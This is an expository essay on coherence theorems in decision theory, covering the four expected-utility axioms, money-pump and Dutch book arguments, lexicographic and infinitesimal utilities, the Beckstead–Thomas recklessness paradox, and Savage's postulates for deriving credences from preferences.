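# Coherence theorems, Dutch books and money-pump arguments

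## Preferences, credences and expected utility

Coherence theorems are a loosely defined family of mathematical results in decision theory and the philosophy of probability. Roughly, they show that if a person's choices or beliefs meet certain consistency conditions, then one can describe that person as assigning probabilities to events and numerical values to outcomes, and as choosing whatever has the highest probability-weighted average value, or expected utility. Many philosophers, economists and statisticians take these results to establish the stronger conclusion that any agent (something that can deliberate and act, usually a person) must have probabilistic beliefs and maximize expected utility to be rational. Whether the theorems support this conclusion is disputed, and much of the dispute is about their assumptions.

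### Preference, indifference and gaps

The basic notion is preference, a comparison between two options. Some economists identify preference with choice, so that whatever a person picks, she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat it as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which then explains the choice. The difference matters because, if preference is choice, a person who has to choose between two options cannot lack a preference between them.

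Decision theorists usually treat "at least as preferred as" as the basic relation and define the other preference relations from it. Someone strictly prefers X to Y if she finds X at least as preferred as Y but not vice versa. She is indifferent between them if she finds each at least as preferred as the other, and she has a preferential gap between them if she finds neither at least as preferred as the other.

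Indifference and preferential gaps are hard to tell apart, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. One test is to improve one of the options slightly. Suppose an agent has two job offers, one at a school in Leeds and one on a research ship, and cannot say that either is better. The school then adds a dollar to the salary. If she was indifferent between the original offers, she should now prefer the school job. If she still has no preference, she had a gap.

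In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) runs the test in the other direction, by making one option slightly worse. He calls the result a souring, a version that is certain to be worse in something the agent cares about and is otherwise the same. He also explains why a test like this is needed to distinguish indifference from a gap. If an agent's preferences satisfied expected utility theory, and every case of indifference were replaced with a gap while nothing else changed, she would be no easier to exploit, and the difference between the two relations would have no practical meaning.

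### Lotteries, credences and utilities

Most choices are between options with uncertain results. A lottery (also called a "prospect") is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. The description of an outcome should include everything the agent cares about.

A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. People have to supply their own credences outside settings like casinos, where the probabilities are known. It isn't obvious how to measure a credence. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, rejected using the intensity of the feeling that goes with a belief, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He proposed using the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief. Bets put a number on this through the odds a person will accept, and Ramsey thought ordinary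 actions were bets too. For example, anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

In *The subjective theory*, Gillies uses bets to measure a person's degree of belief. Mr B names a number q for some event, say rain in London tomorrow. Ms A then chooses the stake S, which may be positive (he bets on rain) or negative (he bets against it). He pays her qS and gets S if it rains. Since he doesn't know which side he will be on when he names q, he has no reason to set it higher or lower than his actual degree of belief. If he names 0.6, he will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains for 60p. Gillies thinks this works in many cases but not all; he doubts that bets can measure belief in a universal scientific law.

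Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, but calculating expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose one fifty-fifty gamble is between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers represented only a ranking, we could replace the 5 with a 10, and the second gamble would look better, with an average of 5.

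Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. The method is to find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could instead be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would make Bangkok 4. For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare one person's utility with another's. Two people might both put Bangkok at 3/4 although one loves all three cities and the other can barely stand any of them.

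The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

Suppose someone's utilities are 0 for £0, 0.7 for £50 and 1 for £100. A fair coin toss for £100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A sure £50 has a utility of 0.7, so she takes it, even though the toss pays the same amount on average. Someone who maximizes expected utility can therefore be cautious about risk, as she is here because the first £50 adds 0.7 to her utility and the second adds only 0.3. She would take the gamble only if the chance of £100 rose above 0.7.

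Expected utility theory does rule out another kind of caution, in which a person gives more weight to the chance of getting nothing because the alternative was certain. This kind is common, and it appears below as a violation of the third axiom.

### The four axioms

Which preferences fit the pattern? The standard answer is a list of four axioms, and none of them mentions utility. (Their formal statement, and the proof that they suffice, belong with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.)

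Completeness is the axiom that of any two options, at least one is weakly preferred to the other, so there are no preferential gaps. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person choosing between an apple and an orange who finds their qualities too different to compare, and so neither prefers one nor is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weightier example, in which the options are two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many people have no idea how to rank these, and it is hard to see why rationality should require them to.

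An agent can satisfy Completeness without storing infinitely many opinions in her head. She only needs a way to rank options when a comparison comes up. Gustafsson compares her to a calculator, which can add any two numbers someone types in without storing a list of sums.

Transitivity is the axiom that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. A coffee drinker might violate it if she can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference, so she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. Each of these preferences is sensible enough on its own, but together they form a cycle.

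Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. A person might prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She violates independence if she also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, on the grounds that she may get nothing either way and might as well go for the larger prize.

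Many people would choose as she does, but no utilities can fit both preferences. Each option in the second pair gives a 2/3 chance of the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. Let the utility of $0 be 0, the utility of $3 million be 1, and the utility of $1 million be m. Her first preference requires m > 1/2, but her second requires 1/3 > (2/3)m, which means m < 1/2.

Continuity is the axiom that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every ordinary difference in value. Someone violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second candy bar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who find this refusal sensible will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they dropped, a gamble with a minuscule chance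 of death and a very good chance of $10. They may be less absolute than they think, or may never have seen crossing the street as a gamble.

### Decision trees and backward induction

The axioms concern preferences at a single moment, but several of the arguments for them involve a sequence of choices. Decision theorists represent such a sequence as a tree, with a choice node wherever the agent chooses, a chance node wherever chance determines what happens next, and an outcome at the end of every branch.

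Ulysses' voyage past the sirens can be drawn as a decision tree with two choice nodes. At the first, he can order the crew to tie him to the mast, in which case he reaches Ithaca somewhat humiliated and has nothing further to decide. If he sails unbound instead, he reaches the second node when he hears the song, and chooses between sailing home with his dignity intact and staying on the island for good. Before he sets out, he ranks the dignified return first, the humiliating return second and the island last.

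Backward induction means starting at the end of the tree, predicting what one would choose at each later point, and using those predictions to choose now. At the second node, hearing the song, Ulysses would stay on the island. Sailing unbound therefore leads to the island, so his effective choice at the first node is between the island and the humiliation of being tied up, and he orders the rope. A naive chooser skips the prediction. He compares the three complete plans, prefers the dignified return, sails unbound, and ends up staying on the island.

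Another possibility is resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan at a point where, without the plan, one would choose differently. A resolute Ulysses sails past the Sirens without being tied to the mast. Whether an agent can do this, and whether it would be rational, matters a great deal for exploitation arguments, because a resolute agent can avoid being exploited in many of the cases they describe.

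Ulysses is a slightly misleading introduction because his tastes change on the way. In Gustafsson's trees, the agent's preferences stay the same and she knows the whole tree in advance, so any trouble she gets into comes from the structure of her preferences. Gustafsson also assumes Decision-Tree Separability, his name for the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, and not on options she has already passed up, which are sunk costs. The resolute chooser in effect denies this principle.

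### Dominance and sure loss

An option is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect or state of the world, and better in none. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. With it, she has a comfortable stroll in any weather. Without it, she has a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Neither option dominates the other, so her choice has to depend on her credence in rain. The theory also allows a strange third option that brings a miserable wet stroll whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home dominates this option because it is better if the day stays dry and no worse if it rains.

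She can rule out the third option without any view about the weather or about risk. This makes dominance an attractive premise, since people who disagree about how cautious to be can still agree on it, provided that the choice doesn't affect which state comes about.

A sure loss is a special case of dominance, in which a set of trades or bets leaves the agent worse off in every state than if she had declined them all. A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent's preferences lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together lose money whatever happens.

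The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a "sure" loss is sure only if the parties actually place and settle the bets. An agent can refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. A sure loss also reflects badly on her only if the exploiter knows no more than she does, because losing money to someone with better information need not be a sign of irrationality.

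### Theorems, arguments and predictions

When the coffee drinker with circular preferences walks into a café, we might make several claims about her that are easy to confuse.

One claim, that no utility function represents her preferences, is a theorem. The utility of one lump would have to exceed that of two, which would have to exceed that of three, which would have to exceed that of one. This is arithmetic, not a criticism of her. The same is true of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Someone who thinks the Independence axiom is silly can still accept the proof.

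Concluding from this that her preferences are irrational requires an argument for the axiom, with premises about rationality that someone might reject. Gustafsson argues that she could face a series of trades in which she would pay for a cup she could have kept for free, that it is irrational to do this knowingly, and that preferences that force a person into irrationality in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

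The argument depends heavily on the last premise. He defends it by saying that there is no "rational luck", so whether she is rational shouldn't depend on whether she happens to run into the wrong barista. He explicitly does not claim that such situations are likely, or that circular preferences harm anyone in practice. A critic can accept what he says about the trades and still hold that preferences which cause trouble only in a contrived café are good enough.

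Neither the theorem nor the argument for the axiom establishes a prediction about real agents. Such a prediction might be that the coffee drinker will lose money, that she will notice that her preferences are circular and revise them, or that people, firms or machines that do well in the world tend to end up as expected utility maximizers. Whether it is true depends on how often someone offers such trades, whether she can refuse them, and how fast she learns, which are empirical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical economics has often used expected utility theory to describe how people actually decide. Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI also depend on a prediction of this sort.

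Among the best-known results, representation theorems start from axioms on preferences and derive utilities, and in some versions credences as well. Exploitation arguments start from a sure loss, with money pumps aimed at preferences and Dutch books at credences. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently founded the betting approach to credence. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and mentioned in passing that a person with incoherent beliefs could have "a book made against him by a cunning better", a phrase that *The Next Swan* quotes. He died in 1930, at 26, and the paper appeared in 1931. De Finetti had by his own account worked out the theory by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Gillies mostly draws on the version in de Finetti (1937), *La prévision*. Dominance arguments involve no bookmaker and compare an agent's credences or decision rule, state by state, with the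 alternatives she could have had. Experiments and field data show how far people depart from the axioms and whether anyone makes money out of it. Models of long-run wealth follow a population of bettors or investors over many rounds to see whose money grows.

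## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the continuity axiom

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns choices in which the agent knows the probabilities, as with a roulette wheel. It starts with a finite set of outcomes. A lottery p gives each outcome x a probability p(x), and these probabilities add up to 1. The lottery ap + (1−a)r yields p with probability a and r otherwise. "p ≽ q" means that the agent likes p at least as much as q, "p ≻ q" that she strictly prefers p, and "p ~ q" that she is indifferent between them.

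This way of describing lotteries assumes, as MIT OpenCourseWare's graduate lecture notes *Decision Making under Risk* do, that the agent cares only about outcomes and their overall probabilities, and can work these out when one lottery leads to another. She therefore treats a prize that requires two heads in a row from a fair coin the same as a one-in-four chance of that prize.

The four axioms, stated formally, are:

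- Completeness: for any p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: for any r and any a above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if ap + (1−a)r ≽ aq + (1−a)r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are chances a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that ap + (1−a)r ≻ q ≻ bp + (1−b)r.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

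p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

*Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives a formal proof that a computer can check, but the argument is short enough to follow by hand. The easy direction is to show that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Such a ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but can't reverse it, and a small enough change in a probability can't reverse a strict preference. The harder direction is to construct u from the axioms.

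### The proof by calibration

Suppose the outcomes are £0, £20, £50 and £100. Completeness and Transitivity put them in order, so there is a best outcome and a worst one. Independence ensures that no lottery is better than the best outcome or worse than the worst. (If the agent is indifferent between the best and the worst, she is indifferent between everything, and u can be 0 throughout.)

A higher chance of the best outcome is always better. Suppose an agent compares a 0.6 chance of £100 with a 0.5 chance, with nothing otherwise, and one ball drawn from ten settles both lotteries. Both pay £100 on five balls and nothing on four. On the remaining ball, the first pays £100 and the second pays nothing. By Independence, she can ignore the nine balls on which the lotteries agree, so she prefers the first.

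Suppose she chooses between a sure £50 and a lottery between £100 and £0, and the chance of £100 slowly rises from 0 to 1. She prefers the £50 at the start and the lottery at the end, and since a higher chance is always better, she switches only once. By Continuity, if she strictly prefers the lottery at some chance, she still prefers it when the chance is very slightly lower, and if she strictly prefers the £50, she still prefers it when the chance is very slightly higher. So neither strict preference can hold at the switching point. By Completeness she can't have a preferential gap there either, so she is indifferent. The chance at that point is u(£50).

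Each outcome now has a matching lottery between £100 and £0. By Independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its match makes the lottery no better or worse. Only £100 and £0 then remain, and the total chance of £100 is Σ p(x)u(x). A lottery's expected utility is therefore the chance of £100, with £0 otherwise, that she would find exactly as good as the lottery. Since she prefers higher chances of £100, Transitivity implies that she ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

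For example, suppose an agent is indifferent between £50 and a 0.7 chance of £100, and between £20 and a 0.4 chance of £100. An even lottery between £50 and £20 is then worth the same to her as a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 chance of £100, so she should prefer a 0.6 chance of £100 to the lottery. We can infer this from the two indifferences without asking her to compare the options directly.

### What the utility numbers mean

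The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they were for the holiday cities. Suppose another function v also represents her preferences. Since she is indifferent between £50 and a 0.7 chance of £100, v(£50) must equal 0.7v(£100) + 0.3v(£0). The same reasoning applies to every outcome, so

v(x) = [v(£100) − v(£0)] · u(x) + v(£0).

In other words, v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, which is called a positive affine transformation of u. Any such transformation represents the same preferences, so her utilities are unique up to a choice of zero and unit.

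A statement about utilities is meaningful only if it stays true under every such transformation. "£50 is 1.75 times as good as £20" fails this test, because adding 1 to every utility lowers the ratio from 0.7/0.4 to 1.7/1.4, or about 1.2. The claim that the step from £20 to £50 is as large as the step from £50 to £100 is meaningful, because both steps are 0.3 on the original scale and remain equal after any such transformation. Their equality means that she is indifferent between a sure £50 and an even lottery between £20 and £100.

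Other transformations change her preferences even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. If we replace u with its square root, an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, the even lottery between £50 and £20 has an expected utility of about 0.73, and she would prefer it to a 0.6 chance of £100. Beyond ranking the outcomes, the numbers describe how she gambles. Whether they also measure something in her mind is a separate question.

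### Utilities without Continuity

The calibration step of the proof fails for the person who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar. Offered one candy bar or a lottery between two candy bars and death, she prefers the one bar whenever the chance of two bars is below 1, and the two bars when it is exactly 1. She is never indifferent, so no number on the scale from death to two bars can represent one bar.

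In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that without Continuity, agents who satisfy the other axioms still maximize expected utility, but their utilities are vectors, or lists of numbers. They compare vectors lexicographically, meaning that the first entry where two vectors differ decides which is better. If one entry is enough to represent an agent's preferences, utility is a single number, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a modern statement of Hausner's theorem.

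We can write her utilities as (1, 2) for two candy bars, (1, 1) for one and (0, 0) for death, where the first entry represents survival and the second candy. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of death, and two bars otherwise, has an expected utility of (0.999999, 1.999998). She prefers one bar for sure, because its first entry is higher. An even chance of one bar or two, with no risk of death, has an expected utility of (1, 1.5). She prefers this to one bar for sure, because the first entries are equal and its second entry is higher.

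These preferences are consistent, but they would be very hard to live by. The candy matters only if two options carry exactly the same risk of death, and hardly any two options in real life do. Someone with these preferences would base almost every decision on survival alone.

Another approach keeps one utility per outcome but uses a larger number system. The real numbers are Archimedean, meaning that any positive number added to itself enough times exceeds any other number. A non-Archimedean system also contains infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, we can give death a utility of 0, one candy bar 1 + ε and two candy bars 1 + 2ε. With a chance d of death, the gamble for two bars is worth (1 − d)(1 + 2ε). This is less than 1 + ε for every real d above 0, so she refuses the gamble at every such d.

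Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove that any complete system of coherent preferences over gambles with numerical payoffs has a utility representation in a number system that extends the reals. Their coherence requirement is modelled on de Finetti's ban on sure loss. An advantage of these number systems is that they can respect dominance more strictly. De Finetti's requirement allows an agent to be indifferent between nothing and a free ticket that might win, if she gives winning a probability of zero. A stricter requirement forbids this indifference, and the ticket can then have an infinitesimal value.

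### Almost a money pump

Even if the theory works without Continuity, Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a rational agent should satisfy it, and he supports this with two exploitation schemes. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Given the other three axioms, she can violate Continuity in only two ways. A lexi-pessimist, like the candy lover, prefers B to any lottery between A and C that carries some chance of C. A lexi-optimist prefers any lottery between A and C to B, as long as it carries some chance of A, like someone who would give up an ordinary good life for even the smallest chance of heaven.

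In the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the candy lover holds a lottery that gives her two candy bars with probability q and otherwise kills her. She strictly prefers two bars to one, so there should be some small amount, say a cent, that she would pay to have two rather than one. She also prefers one bar to any lottery with a risk of death. By Transitivity, she prefers two bars minus a cent to her lottery, so she pays an exploiter a cent to remove the risk. She would pay the same cent whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion trillion.

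In the Lexi-Optimist Pump, by contrast, the agent holds C and the exploiter sells her a chance of A for a fixed payment. She accepts however small the chance is, so he can collect the payment and almost certainly never have to deliver A.

In both cases the agent gets something for her money, either a little more safety or a slight chance of heaven. So she does not violate the principle behind Gustafsson's other money pumps, which forbids knowingly ending up with a souring of something she could have kept for free. A more ingenious sequence of trades wouldn't make her violate it either. An agent with lexicographic utilities satisfies the other three axioms, so in any finite decision tree she can look ahead and carry out the plan with the highest expected utility vector. A plan that leads to a souring of another available option never has the highest vector.

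Gustafsson therefore relies on a broader principle, Limit Unexploitability, which also forbids paying a fixed amount for an outcome that is arbitrarily likely to be the soured version of what one had. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the original but still finds it compelling, and he calls the result "almost a money-pump argument".

A lexi-optimist could reply that A is infinitely better than C, so a cent for a tiny chance of A is a bargain. Gustafsson answers that the lexi-optimist should then be willing to pay any finite amount for the tiniest increase in the chance of A, which seems fanatical. This may be right, but the objection is now that certain trade-offs are unreasonable, not that the agent can be exploited, and agents who satisfy all four axioms can face a very similar objection.

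### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

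If her utility is proportional to years of happy life, each trade multiplies her expected utility by 9.99, so she should accept them all. She satisfies Continuity, because for any particular prize there is a chance so small that she would refuse it. But the devil can always increase the prize faster than he reduces the chance.

The problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, it ranks that probability of some larger finite payoff above the sure payoff. They call a theory *timid* if, in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, makes a slight drop in its probability worthwhile. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff always makes the next slight drop worthwhile, and a finite series of slight drops can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive number. By Transitivity,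 the last gamble is then better than the original sure payoff, which makes the theory reckless. So every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive.

The four axioms, applied to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, allow utilities to be bounded or unbounded. If they are unbounded, then for any payoff x and any probability p above zero, some payoff is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of getting it is better than getting x for certain. If they are bounded, expected utility theory is timid, meaning that in some cases no payoff, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning.

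Unbounded utilities can violate Continuity when lotteries have infinitely many outcomes. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. An agent with unbounded utilities who accepts this gamble as an option will prefer any nonzero chance of it to any finite payoff, which violates Continuity. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point back at least to Kenneth Arrow in 1965. Continuity can therefore hold for these gambles only if utilities are bounded.

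Recklessness also leads to violations of Continuity if infinite payoffs are possible. A reckless agent prefers a chance, however tiny, of some huge finite payoff to any sure finite payoff. An infinite payoff is better than the huge one, so she must also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff to the sure one. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a future civilization is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. It has to choose between building a utopia and researching ways to achieve an infinite payoff. If it is reckless, it will probably keep spending nearly everything on the research as long as any doubt remains.

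Timidity has strange consequences too. Suppose that, on a timid theory, a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number, however large. We can improve the first gamble so that, if it pays off, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is clearly better. Changing those numbers to 100,000 and 998 is better again. After 1,000 such improvements, the gamble saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. By Transitivity it is better than the original gamble, which contradicts the theory.

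Bounded utilities also make the value of helping people depend on distant events we can't affect. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, total utility might already be near its limit, and greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives today would add almost nothing.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. But almost any outcome has a tiny probability when described in enough detail. Ten happy years, for example, could play out in countless slightly different ways. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. The ranking of gambles then still depends heavily on the exact probability threshold. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one good life.

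Defenders of recklessness can say that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, because people find it hard to imagine enormous payoffs and would suspect a trick or a hallucination if they received the devil's offer in real life. I think this weakens the deathbed example considerably but does less to explain away the conflict with dominance. Beckstead and Thomas use recklessness to construct a gamble that is better than each of its possible outcomes, without assuming expected utility theory. Someone who held this gamble would wish she could swap her winnings for another go, whatever she won.

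Being unsure which moral theory is right may not protect someone from recklessness. Suppose she gives some credence to several moral theories, and both she and the theories rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that she prefers one gamble to another whenever some of the theories rank it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with every weight positive. If one of the theories has unbounded utilities, the sum is normally unbounded too, which makes her reckless even if she thinks that theory is almost certainly false. Beckstead and Thomas say that one could reasonably take this as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

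## How Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker derive probabilities from preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given. When they aren't known, a theorem has to derive both the agent's credences and her utilities from her preferences. Ramsey sketched such a derivation, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave a full one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

### Savage's postulates

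Savage starts with a set of states, which are ways the world might be, and a set of outcomes. Exactly one state is actual, and the agent doesn't know which. An event is a set of states, so "rain tomorrow" is the set of states in which it rains tomorrow. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home gives a miserable stroll in the rainy states and a comfortable one in the dry states.

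In Savage's framework, the agent ranks all acts, and every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, even if nobody could perform it. This includes constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. The agent prefers one outcome to another if she prefers the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second.

Savage's seven postulates, in the version that Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, take from the economist Peter Fishburn, are roughly:

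- P1: Her preferences over acts satisfy Completeness and Transitivity.
- P2: If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states.
- P3: If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event, unless she treats the event as impossible.
- P4: If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would still do so if the prize were different.
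- P5: She prefers at least one outcome to some other outcome.
- P6: If she prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however good or bad, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting this outcome into either act on any one of them would not change her preference.
- P7: If she prefers an act to every outcome that a second act might give, she doesn't prefer the second act. Likewise, if she prefers every outcome of the second act to the first act, she doesn't prefer the first.

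By Savage's theorem, her preferences satisfy these postulates if and only if she ranks acts by expected utility for some probability P over events and some bounded utility function u. If an act gives outcome x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in E₂ and so on, its expected utility is P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + …. P is unique, and u is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out, she need not be aware of P or u. The postulates leave the content of her beliefs almost entirely open. Two people can both satisfy them even if one gives rain a credence of 0.01 and the other 0.99.

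In 2020, Hartmann showed that P3 follows from Savage's other six postulates, although decision theorists seem to have assumed for more than sixty years that none of the postulates followed from the rest. Harju and colleagues then constructed, for each of the remaining postulates, preferences that violate it and satisfy all the others, so P3 is the only one that Savage could have left out. An agent who violates P3 must also violate another postulate, so leaving it out doesn't make the theory more permissive.

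### Probability first, then utility

Suppose someone can choose between £100 if it rains tomorrow and £100 if the home team wins. The prize is the same either way, so if she prefers to bet on rain, it must be because she thinks rain is more likely. Savage defines E as more probable than F for an agent if she would rather stake a prize on E. His postulate P4 ensures that her preference would be the same if the prize were £5 or a car.

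P2 makes these comparisons behave like probabilities. Suppose she thinks horse A is more likely to win a race than horse B. She now compares a bet that pays if A or C wins with a bet that pays if B or C wins. The two bets agree if C wins, so by P2 she can ignore this case, and she prefers the first bet. "A or C" is therefore more probable than "B or C", as it should be if probabilities add up. (Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem is the best-known case in which many people violate P2.)

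This gives her a ranking of events from less to more likely, but not yet numbers. *Great Expectations. Part I* explains that the first five postulates don't guarantee a unique probability, and that P6 is needed to get one. P6 ensures that the states can be divided as finely as we like, as they could be if she also had views about a long series of coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely results. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 614 of these results, but would rather bet on a set of 615 than on rain, her credence in rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the range, and in the limit only one number fits.

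The second step is to find her utilities. Since every event now has a probability, each act with finitely many outcomes amounts to a lottery. Savage shows that she is indifferent between acts that amount to the same lottery, and that her preferences over these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the calibration method gives her utilities. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) note that Savage made P6 slightly stronger than probability alone requires, because the second step also relies on it. In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the derivation by letting acts have lotteries with known probabilities as their outcomes. A roulette wheel can then serve as the measuring device, and finitely many states are enough.

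Utilities have to be bounded because Savage allows every assignment of outcomes to states, which would otherwise include versions of the St Petersburg gamble.

### Constant acts and divisible events

Some of the postulates are plausible requirements of rationality. P6 is harder to see as one, because it requires infinitely many states. Harju and colleagues give the example of an agent who is certain which state is the actual one and ranks acts by their outcomes in that state. She maximizes expected utility, with a probability of 1 on that state. But she violates P6, because however finely the states are divided, one of the events contains the state she is certain of.

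A defender can reply that the agent doesn't need to have all these preferences, as long as she could add them to the ones she has without becoming irrational. For instance, someone who has never thought about a long series of coin tosses could form views about one. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, finds this reply plausible for Completeness and for divisible events, but not for constant acts, because a reasonable agent might regard such acts as impossible.

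Savage gives a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. The corresponding constant act gives the agent this swim in every state, including those in which the lake is frozen and her friends are abroad. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that many less extreme acts are also causally impossible. For example, the agent may have to rank a gamble in which tomorrow's weather is fine if a coin lands heads, although the coin cannot affect the weather.

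Broome also objects that a swim isn't really an outcome. She might get a cramp and drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are, but her utilities were supposed to be separate from her credences. One way to separate them is to describe outcomes in full detail. But a full description includes the weather, and an outcome that includes rain can't occur in a dry state. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, observes that such fully specific outcomes are incompatible with Savage's assumption that every assignment of outcomes to states is an act.

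Other theories have trouble avoiding the problem. Fishburn's theory doesn't use constant acts, but it requires that, for any two events, the agent prefers some act given the first event to the same act given the second. Joyce asks what this act could be if the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace and happiness.

### When money is worth more in the sun

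Savage also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Some violations show up in an agent's choices. In an example by Harju and colleagues, an agent thinks odd- and even-numbered states are equally likely. One prize is worth 1 to her in odd states and 2 in even states, and a larger prize is worth 3 in both. She would rather stake the smaller prize on even, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.5, but she doesn't mind where she stakes the larger one. This violates P4, so Savage's theorem doesn't apply to her.

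Other violations are invisible. Suppose someone gives rain and dry weather a credence of 1/2 each, and a pound is always worth 1 to her. An act that pays £x if it rains and £y if it stays dry has an expected utility of

½ · x + ½ · y.

Now suppose that someone else gives rain a credence of 2/3, but a pound is worth only 0.75 to him if it rains and 1.5 if it stays dry, perhaps because he spends his money on picnics. For him, the same act has an expected utility of

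⅔ · 0.75x + ⅓ · 1.5y = ½ · x + ½ · y.

They make the same choices. If Gillies's Mr B had the second set of attitudes, he would price a £1 ticket on rain at 50p even though his credence in rain was 2/3.

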